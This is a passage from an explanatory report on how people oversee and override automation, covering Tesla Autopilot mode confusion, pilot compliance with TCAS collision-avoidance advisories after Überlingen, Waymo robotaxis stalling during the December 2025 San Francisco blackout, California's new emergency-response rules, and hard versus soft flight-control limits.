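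Researchers have seen some drivers on public roads wrongly believe that a Level 2 system was on, and others fail to activate functions they meant to use. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* analysed video of people driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and concluded that the design did not properly support drivers in their monitoring role. The analysis sorted events into themes, which helps identify kinds of error but does not show how often they occur.

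Even a low error rate could mean frequent mistakes. If a commuter's car changed mode ten times a day and the driver misread one change in 100, the driver would make a mistake every ten days. Most mistakes might last a second or two, but a count would not distinguish those from the rare one that lasted until the next bend.

Some Tesla owners interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said that they had to nudge the steering wheel to show that they were paying attention, but that a slightly stronger nudge could accidentally disengage the automation. Another owner said that holding the wheel could disengage the system when the car jerked it. A driver who does not notice the disengagement may believe that the car is still steering.

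Pipkorn's test car required drivers to hold down two buttons for about 0.6 seconds, which makes an accidental change unlikely but is harder to remember in an emergency than a light nudge. In one experiment with 17 drivers, four failed to switch the automation off at the first attempt after a 14-minute automated drive, though all of them had managed it after a drive of less than five minutes.

### Supervised driving on public roads

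A silent failure can be fatal when nobody corrects it. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, from the US insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), describes a March 2019 crash in Florida in which a Tesla Model 3 went under the side of a tractor-trailer, killing the driver. Preliminary findings from the crash investigation showed that Autopilot was engaged and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. IIHS reports the same pattern in a 2018 crash in California and a 2016 crash in Florida.

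Holding the wheel might not have saved these drivers. On the test track, seven of the nine drivers in the hands-on-wheel groups who hit the object had been holding the wheel 15 seconds earlier. The absence of detected hands could also have several explanations, including distraction, sleep and misplaced trust.

A record that automation was engaged during a crash also does not prove that the automation caused it. *Crash scenarios involving supervised automation* (2026), a presentation from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, includes collisions in which a vehicle was reversing. The automated vehicle had no safety driver in 168 of these collisions, and another vehicle struck it in 163 of those.

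Surveys suggest that many owners are comfortable supervising less than they should. According to The Autopian's *New IIHS Study Confirms What We Suspected About Tesla's Autopilot*, 53 percent of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable letting it drive without watching the road, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise is the only one of the three that doesn't require contact with the wheel, and it tracks the driver's eyes with a camera instead. Its users' answers could reflect that design, the kind of person who buys the car, or the roads they drive on. Drivers who say they are comfortable looking away may not actually do so.

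Attention reminders looked less effective in a longer study than on the test track. Victor's reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road, but that test lasted only half an hour. In the longer study, 14 people who were new to partial automation used Autopilot in a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They learned how the monitoring worked and when they could get away with doing something else. They spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more, which triggered more first-stage reminders. They also learned to answer the reminders faster, so fewer warnings escalated, which would have looked like an improvement if only escalated warnings had been counted.

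### Supervised and eyes-off systems on sale in 2026

Most automated driving systems available to private buyers still need a driver to supervise them. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its eyes-off (Level 3) system from the updated 7 Series this year, and that Mercedes-Benz was expected to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, switched off regularly, and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Stellantis shelved its own eyes-off programme in 2025. Carmakers are liable while a Level 3 system is driving, so they have another reason to prefer supervised Level 2 systems.

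Supervised systems are taking over more of the journey. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is still a Level 2 system on privately owned cars, according to TimesLIVE. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a Mercedes system that can drive from start to destination, including through cities, while the driver watches with hands on the wheel. A separate hands-free system for approved US highways will follow in spring 2027 and will work at up to 85 mph, or 38 metres per second.

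These systems are becoming more like the car on the Swedish test track, which drove so well for 30 minutes that some people stopped expecting to intervene. Greater reliability should prevent some crashes by leaving fewer mistakes for drivers to catch, but it also gives drivers less practice at catching them, as Bainbridge warned. Whether it improves safety overall depends on whether errors become rarer faster than drivers get worse at noticing them, which a test with one deliberate failure per driver cannot measure.

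Several carmakers still plan to sell eyes-off systems. Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 driving in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027. Ford plans to introduce its system in 2028. General Motors will start with an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then move to its best-selling large SUVs and pickups, but Walford (2026) gives no date for the wider rollout in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Until many more of these cars are on the road, estimates of how owners respond to takeover requests will still depend mainly on studies using simulators or cars with hidden drivers.

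## Records of how operators answer warnings and commands

Carmakers have few records of how owners respond to takeover requests, but aviation has extensive records of how pilots respond to a comparable command. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues resolution advisories, which are orders to pilots to climb, descend or change vertical speed. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and follow the order by hand, although Airbus offers an autopilot function that can do so. Ground radar stations record both the order and what the aircraft does next.

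### Two opposite orders

TCAS works independently of air traffic controllers. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of the Überlingen collision, TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate how soon each will reach its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew to look for traffic 48 seconds before that point and issues a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio to order one crew to climb and the other to descend.

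TCAS assumes that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates vertically at a quarter of the force of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. A level aircraft then takes 3.1 seconds to reach the usual target of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the 26.9 seconds that remain, it holds that speed:

height change = ½ × 3.1 × 25 + 26.9 × 25 ≈ 710 feet

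If both crews obey, the aircraft pass about 1,420 feet apart, though in practice TCAS weakens its orders once the gap is large enough. If one crew obeys and the other stays level, they pass 710 feet apart. If one crew obeys and the other climbs or descends with it at the same rate, the gap is zero. The crew that obeys cannot correct this by flying more accurately, because the gap also depends on what the other crew does.

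### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was working alone, and a late arrival at another airport forced him to move between two workstations ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar. It had also disabled the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

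| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | The senior Tupolev pilot says "Descend!" |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
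| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the traffic is at "2 o'clock" |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent while the controller is busy on the other radio channel |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 5 | A Tupolev copilot says "It says 'climb'" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. Each aircraft had descended 1,110 feet, so they were still at the same height. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed safely beneath it.

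The Tupolev crew had heard the order. When the first climb order came, the copilot, who had no assigned duties on the flight, pointed out the conflict and was told that the controller was guiding them down. By then the crew had decided to descend. The controller's last message may have added to the confusion, because it placed the Boeing at 2 o'clock, which means ahead and to the right, when the Boeing was approaching from the left.

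The Tupolev crew's manual supported their choice by describing controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, although it also told pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted. The Boeing operator's manual clearly put the advisory first. In its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, found two immediate causes, which were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew descended against the advisory. It also attributed the accident to incomplete and partly contradictory international rules.

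Other crews had faced similar conflicts. A EUROCONTROL (2002) bulletin from the same month describes a controller who told a Boeing 737 to descend when it was less than 5 nautical miles from an ATR 72 approaching head-on. A few seconds later, the ATR received a TCAS command to descend too.

### The rule since Überlingen

Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, now explicitly requires pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) sets out the international rule, which requires pilots to respond immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, windshear or nearby ground take priority over TCAS.

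This decision is made in advance, as Bainbridge recommended for fast-moving failures. It suits TCAS because a crew deciding for itself cannot see which order the other crew has received, and the controller does not know either until someone reports it.

Engineers also changed the software. TCAS version 7.0 failed to reverse its advisories if two aircraft climbed or descended together within 100 feet of each other, much as the two aircraft near Überlingen had done. Version 7.1 detects when one aircraft is not responding and can reverse the advisory to the other, but only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest.

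The same mistake recurred despite a clear rule. On 10 June 2011, TCAS ordered a business jet over Switzerland to climb, and nine seconds later a controller told it to descend. The crew, both management pilots, obeyed the controller and passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of an Airbus A319. *TCAS RA Survey*, an article on the safety website SKYbrary, reports that investigators found no explanation for the crew's choice.

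### What pilots say they do

Before 2017, estimates of how often pilots failed to follow advisories ranged from 1 to 35 percent. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, therefore ran an online survey with IATA's support, and 3,800 pilots answered. About 36 percent had received at least one advisory in the previous five years. Counting "three or more" as three, those who gave a number had received:

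760 × 1 + 395 × 2 + 166 × 3 = 2,048 advisories

Of these pilots, 194 said they had at least once been unable to follow an advisory or had not followed it precisely. Only 139 of them said how often. EUROCONTROL assumed that the frequency was similar for the rest, which gives an estimate of 229 such advisories, or 11 percent of the total.

The most common reason for not following an advisory, given by 59 of 131 pilots (45 percent), was that they could see the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Another 20 said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 14 cited being close to the ground. Only five cited a contradictory instruction from a controller. EUROCONTROL thinks that up to 38 percent of the reasons may be legitimate, but it does not count seeing the other aircraft as one of them.

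In one of its examples, TCAS ordered the pilot of an Avro RJ100 airliner to climb because of a nearby ultralight aircraft. The pilot saw the ultralight, judged that it was already above the airliner and decided to pass underneath. The ultralight was in fact 200 feet below. TCAS reversed its order as the airliner descended through the ultralight's height, and the two aircraft passed 200 feet apart vertically and about 130 metres apart horizontally.

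### What radar recorded

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds but could not score 144 because the recordings lacked the vertical speed limit, which left 1,032.

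The stricter scoring method, Method A, checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. By this measure, pilots followed 38 percent of the advisories, responded too weakly to 24 percent and flew in the opposite direction in 34 percent. The last figure caused alarm, and *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a statement from the international pilots' and controllers' associations (IFALPA and IFATCA), repeated it as evidence that pilots had manoeuvred the wrong way.

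Most of them probably had not. Of the 348 "opposite" responses, 315 were to orders to level off. TCAS typically issues such an order when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height and another aircraft is at the next level. Suppose a pilot is climbing at 2,500 feet per minute, reacts in five seconds and slows the climb at exactly the expected rate. After eight seconds the vertical speed is:

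2,500 − 3 × 483 ≈ 1,050 feet per minute

The aircraft is still climbing, so Method A can count a textbook response as opposite. Eight seconds is also too short to reverse direction. A pilot descending at 1,500 feet per minute who must climb at the same rate needs five seconds to react and another 6.2 seconds to make the change.

Method B, the more lenient scoring, allows for the aircraft's initial vertical speed, the reaction time and the expected acceleration. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. By this measure, pilots followed 55 percent of the advisories and flew opposite to 1 percent. The main figures for Method B cover only 894 advisories, but the study's breakdown by initial flight path covers 1,029 and gives the same percentages, so the missing cases do not explain the improvement over the stricter scoring.

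The share of advisories followed also rose to 55 percent when Michalski and Drozdowski applied Method A at 12 seconds instead of eight, counting only advisories that lasted that long. They suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, but say that only data recorded on board can show which method is better. Method B seems the fairer test of whether pilots obeyed, because it does not require a manoeuvre that TCAS does not expect.

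### Why the survey and the radar disagree

EUROCONTROL also asked pilots what they had done when they did not follow an advisory. Applying those answers to its 11 percent estimate allows a rough comparison:

| Response | Survey | Radar, Method A | Radar, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 89% | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 4% | 24% | 31% |
| No response | 5% | Not separated | 9% |
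| Opposite direction | 0.6% | 34% | 1% |
| Stronger than required | 1% | 4% | 4% |

The survey and Method B give nearly the same rate of opposite responses, and their rates for pilots who did nothing differ by less than a factor of two. Most of the remaining gap comes from weak responses, which are about eight times as common in the radar data. A pilot who begins to climb and then hears that the conflict is over may honestly remember following the order, without knowing that the climb was too slow. Pilots may also have been reluctant to report breaking a rule, even anonymously.

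The survey also drew volunteers from around the world and covered five years, while the radar study covered one region for one year. The survey included advisories that ended before the pilot could respond, many of which the radar study excluded. Removing them would lower the survey's 11 percent and widen the gap. EUROCONTROL cites data collected in 2011 from aircraft at cruising heights. These look more like Method B, with 21 percent flown at the wrong vertical speed, 11 percent with no reaction and 3 percent in the opposite direction.

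Even by the more lenient method, pilots followed only 85 of the 270 orders to climb or descend (31 percent), which were the most demanding orders, and did not respond to 63. The time needed to reverse direction cannot fully explain this low rate. Of the 38 aircraft flying level when the order came, only two followed it and 24 made no measurable response.

The consequences are harder to measure because few of the encounters were close. In 18 encounters that began with an order to descend, the average vertical separation at the closest point was 407 feet when pilots followed the order, 295 feet when they responded too weakly, and 60 feet in the two cases where Method A scored the response as opposite.

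Some crews had no advisory to follow. In two weeks of recordings covering 122,068 airline flights, 1.4 percent had no working TCAS, and another 0.6 percent spent at least five minutes in a mode that warns of traffic but issues no commands. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The mistake is easy to miss because the display still shows nearby aircraft.

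The 2022 results are the latest compliance figures in these sources. The SKYbrary summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, updated in March 2025, still gives them. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office FOCA, reports that the frequency of advisories was stable from 2022 to 2024 but does not give the proportion that pilots followed. IATA planned to add measures based on Method B to its flight-data service for airlines in 2025. These measures could provide the on-board evidence the radar study lacked.

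### Advisories that pilots did not need

In a much larger study, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) analysed 80,955 encounters near large US airports in which TCAS first ordered a climb or a descent. They counted a response if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of 400 feet per minute in the ordered direction within 15 seconds. Pilots met even this easy standard only 56 percent of the time.

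| Situation | Pilots who responded |
|---|---|
| Order to descend | 77% |
| Order to climb | 44% |
| Aircraft approaching parallel runways | 45% |
| Order that reversed the current climb or descent | 29% |
| Order that reversed it during a parallel approach | 7% |

These pilots may not have been breaking a rule, because the FAA lets American crews disregard an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay clear of it. Londner and Moss also cite an analysis in which 51 percent of US advisories occurred when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet vertically. TCAS had detected real aircraft in these cases, but the advisory was often unnecessary.

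Unnecessary orders give pilots a reason to doubt later ones, which may help explain the low response on parallel approaches. Pilots on these approaches can also often see the other aircraft, and obeying an order to climb means abandoning the landing. Radar data cannot show which of these reasons led a pilot not to comply. Pilots are unlikely to tire of advisories through repetition, since EUROCONTROL puts the rate at about one per 5,500 to 6,500 flight hours, or one every eight or nine years for a pilot who flies 700 hours a year. Stories from colleagues, or regular flights into one busy airport, could still make TCAS seem unreliable.

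A high rate of unnecessary advisories does not justify ignoring them, because a collision is so much worse than an unneeded climb. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters and found that assuming pilots were equally likely to obey every climb or descend order underestimated the risk of collision, because real pilots tended to be less responsive in the encounters where obeying would have helped most.

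### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have better evidence on whether overrides are justified. When a clinician orders a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose. The clinician can usually override the warning by giving a reason, which reviewers can later compare with the patient's record.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 alerts are unnecessary. A clinician who judges each alert correctly overrides 90 of them, while one who dismisses every alert unread overrides all 100, including the ten necessary ones.

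A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor, that clinicians are careless, or both. Only a review of individual cases can distinguish these explanations.

Frequent false alerts could also make a careful clinician careless. If nine in ten alerts are unnecessary, reading them rarely changes the decision, so a busy clinician has a reason to stop reading them.

The comparison gives two reasons to be cautious about the TCAS figures. An override rate does not show how many overrides were mistakes, and an average can hide the difference between types of alert that people should ignore and types they should obey. The radar studies need reviewers, like those in the hospital, who can check what each crew saw and knew.

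A hospital's override rate would not apply to pilots. A clinician can often take a minute to read the record or call a pharmacist, and a pharmacist or nurse may catch a mistake before the patient receives the drug. A pilot has about five seconds to respond, and no colleague can check the decision afterwards. A clinician may also see more alerts in a day than a pilot sees in a career, so fatigue from repetition is a more plausible explanation for overrides in hospitals. A clinician's override does not change what is safe for the next patient, but a pilot who descends when commanded to climb can make it dangerous for the other aircraft's crew to obey their own command.

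## Driverless cars that stop or refuse to move

A pilot who doubts a collision-avoidance order already has the controls, but anyone who wants to overrule a driverless taxi must first get access to its controls or reach someone who has access. Much of the published evidence concerns Waymo, which runs about 3,000 driverless taxis in the United States. San Francisco officials complain mainly that its cars stand still when somebody needs them to move.

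### Who can override a car with no driver

Passengers can do the least when a driverless car stops. Under California's rules, they may summon the car and enter a destination but have no role in driving it. Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that if a car cannot continue, riders should stay seated and belted, though they may leave if they think that is better. Support staff contact riders when the software detects an interrupted trip, and riders can call them through the car's screen or the app. In May 2026 Waymo submitted further procedures for rider safety during disruptions, at the request of the commission's staff, according to Huneycutt (2026), a manager there.

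Police and firefighters have more options. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes what firefighters do when a car is in their way. They try hand signals, and if the car does not respond, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. Its staff may then move the car remotely or, if they cannot, release it for a firefighter to drive.

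Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) explains how a responder takes over its Jaguar I-PACE:

1. Open a door and keep it open. The car will not drive itself while a door is open. If the doors are locked, the responder can ask Waymo to unlock them or, when entry is urgent, break a window.
2. Phone Waymo's hotline, or press one of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel to start a call with its staff.
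3. Ask the staff to authorise manual mode, and prove identity if they request it.
4. Try to change gear. If the gear selector works, the car is in manual mode.

The gear selector, parking brake and off button do not work until the staff agree. This interlock presumably stops thieves and pranksters from driving the car away. The steering-wheel button's name can cause mode confusion, because pressing the button starts a phone call without disengaging anything.

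A responder who cannot reach Waymo can still disable the car by cutting its 12-volt supply, but nobody can then shift it out of Park or release the parking brake. Responders normally need Waymo's permission to drive the car, though not to immobilise it. If they cannot reach Waymo in an emergency, the guide allows them to move the car by other means, and warns that this will probably damage the sensors.

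### Do remote staff command or advise?

*Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, distinguishes between two remote jobs. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a revised goal, or tells it to come to a safe stop, but does not drive it.

The definition does not specify whether the software must follow the advice. Waymo wrote in a 2024 post about its remote staff that the software controls the car at all times and does not rely solely on their input. This suggests that the software can reject advice it assesses as unsafe. San Francisco's deputy fire chief has said that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car, but an onlooker cannot tell whether the software rejected the advice, the connection failed or the car was physically stuck.

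Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated remote assistance, found that companies also differ widely in their policies and the qualifications they require, and asked the federal road-safety regulator to look into it.

Although remote assistants only advise, a Waymo car that requests confirmation before proceeding waits until somebody replies. Waiting is cautious when a single car has a prompt assistant, but it can block streets when hundreds of cars send requests at once.

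### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

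A modest overload can produce long waits. Suppose 20 assistants each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 40. If 30 requests arrive each minute, cars wait only briefly. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 300 / 40 = 7.5 minutes to reach an assistant.

Waymo's filing and the city's together give this sequence:

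| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights have failed |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | Emergency staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
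| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A stationary Waymo car also held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. The backlog explains much of what happened that evening, but it probably doesn't explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before requests surged.

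Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis in the jam were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free the cars in a particular order. No single remote assistant could remove this cause of the jam, and staff who treat each car as a separate problem may not free them in the right order.

The same surge made it harder for responders to override the cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, averaging about five minutes each and totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. According to SFMTA, dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed them on 8 June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

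### The March 2026 hearing and Waymo's changes

City supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that emergency officials objected that the company's stalled cars were turning police and firefighters into "default roadside assistance". Waymo took responsibility for the poor communication and apologised. It knew of two cars that responders had moved, but the city's records document at least four such incidents. The true number is probably higher, because city staff put the emergency ahead of paperwork.

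KQED reports that Waymo has a remote workforce of 70 people for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some work in the Philippines, which alarmed one supervisor, but Waymo's product director said their location had made no difference. That is plausible, since a long queue delays a car wherever the assistant is. The number of assistants on duty that evening would be more useful than the size of the workforce. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport planning agency, notes that Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

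Waymo has added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The company also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

Having the cars ask less often should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Whether this makes the cars more dangerous depends on how often the assistants refused requests. If they refused one in 10,000, the check added a lot of delay for very little protection, but if they refused one in 50, the cars may now make some crossings that a person would have stopped. Waymo's accounts of the power cut do not include the refusal rate.

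### Blocked ambulances and emergency scenes

On 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The right fix depends on why a car is in the way. More remote staff would help when a car is waiting for a response from them, but not when it has failed to recognise an emergency.

The US road-safety regulator treated such events as a wider problem. In a letter to driverless-car developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and traffic cones. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency", rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and announced meetings with developers by the end of the month.

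The letter emphasises what the cars fail to perceive, whereas Waymo's account of the power cut emphasises the queue for human help. The early incident at the substation suggests that both problems can occur together. The letter names no company and gives no number of incidents, so it cannot show whether interference is increasing per car or only because there are more cars.

### California's rules for answering and clearing the way

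California approved new rules on 28 April 2026, and the main emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies that run driverless cars to certify that:

- staff who know the car's situation will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds;
- a responder near the car can reach them equally fast through a two-way voice device;
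- remote staff can immobilise the car, let a responder move it, "or" make it move as the responder directs;
- the company will direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic message.

These rules directly address the 53-minute call but do less about a car that will not move after somebody answers. The word "or" leaves some doubt about whether a company needs all three abilities or only one. The two-minute limit applies to sending the direction, so a stalled car could receive it and still not move. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department adopted this wording after commenters objected that its draft went beyond the underlying state law.

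The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is stricter in tone. It says that cars already inside a restricted zone must leave, and that a company may have its permit limited or suspended for violations. It also lists access to manual override systems among the requirements, although the deployment rule sets conditions for an override only "if" the car has one.

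The dispute has continued under the new rules. KQED reports that a San Francisco supervisor sent a letter of inquiry about a traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, three days after the emergency provisions took effect, and that the mayor has also written to press for changes.

### When a car should stay where it is

A driverless car that moves when it should stay still can do more harm than one that blocks a street. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. According to the state's order suspending Cruise's permits, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change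 how their software responded after a crash.

Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. California's current rules still require companies to explain how a car with a failed driving system will move clear of traffic where practicable. Pulling over was dangerous in the Cruise crash because the software had not detected where the pedestrian was. Waymo's guide describes a simpler response, in which its Jaguar brakes to a full stop after detecting a collision and alerts the company's staff.

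Under the rule for overriding, no single default suits every stop. If dragging a person would be 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay still unless the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. The chance is normally far below that at a dark traffic light with no sign of a collision, but far above it after the car has hit a pedestrian. An ambulance waiting behind the car makes staying still more harmful, but somebody should check that nobody is underneath before the car moves.

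A firefighter beside the car can look underneath it, while a remote assistant depends largely on the car's own cameras and data. The assistant may therefore repeat the car's mistake, just as the Patriot operators accepted their computer's misclassification of an aircraft. This is a good reason to let responders at the scene take control quickly once they have checked around the car, but a weaker reason to let remote staff force a car to move after a crash.

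### What the counts leave out

The figures for the San Francisco power cut vary greatly with what each organisation counted:

| Count for 20 December 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars that operated in the affected area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Stops of two minutes or more in that area | 1,593 |
| Cars that Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved | 62 |
| Separate incidents in city records, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42 |
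| Incidents in city records on the previous Saturday | 6 |

Waymo's cars stopped more than 1,500 times, an average of about two stops per car. KQED and SFCTA both describe this figure as the number of stalled cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld the figure as a trade secret. Waymo disclosed it three weeks later.

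More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, but this does not show how often remote assistance succeeded. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it cannot always tell afterwards whether the help was necessary. Some cars may only have been stuck in traffic. The percentage also ignores how long the stops lasted, so a car that left unaided after 40 minutes counts the same as one that left after two.

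The figures do not give a failure rate for dark traffic lights either. If every long stop had happened at one, there would have been about 23 long stops for every 100 successful crossings. The true figure must be lower, because Waymo attributes some stops to congestion and other drivers, but it has not published the breakdown. It also gave no count of long stops on an ordinary Saturday for comparison.

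To judge remote assistance, researchers would need the number of trips, miles and requests, how long each car waited, and how often the remote assistant's answer was correct. Published rates are scarce. Cruise's chief executive said in November 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. This figure indicates the staff's workload, but not how often the cars needed help or whether the help worked. Waymo reports 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. That is important for overall safety, but it does not measure how often Waymo's cars obstruct ambulances.

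California's new rules require companies to report miles driven and "vehicle immobilizations", which would make it possible to calculate a rate per mile. But an immobilisation counts only if the car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. That definition would exclude nearly all of the 1,593 stops during the power cut. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on the shorter stops, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for its regular reports, and San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such claims.

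## Tests of designs for displays, training and control authority

Engineers decide long before an emergency whether a person or the automation has the final say. Their rules can make a driverless taxi wait for confirmation or limit how far an airline pilot can pull the nose up. Airbus and Boeing have chosen different rules for their airliners.

### Hard and soft limits

In the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777, computers process the pilot's commands before the control surfaces move. The two aircraft respond differently to extreme commands in normal operation:

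| | Airbus A320 (hard limits) | Boeing 777 (soft limits) |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching a stall | Full back stick gives the highest permitted angle of attack and no more | The column becomes heavier and then shakes, but the pilot can keep pulling |
| Steep bank | The computers stop the roll at 67 degrees | The wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can hold the bank |
| Hard pull-up | The computers allow 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g) with flaps retracted | The pull takes more force, with no fixed limit |

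The argument for hard limits is that they let a pilot act quickly and without holding back. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back, and the computers keep the aircraft just short of a stall. With soft limits, the pilot has to find that point by feel, and may pull too gently or, like the Colgan captain, much too hard.

Advocates of soft limits, which pilots can override, argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that a damaged aircraft is better than a crash. An airliner's structure must withstand 2.5 g without permanent damage and 3.75 g without breaking. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew's recovery put roughly 5 g on the aircraft and bent parts of it, but everyone on board survived.

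A rough calculation indicates how much the extra authority is worth. The height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is approximately:

height lost = speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) / (9.81 × (load in g − 1))

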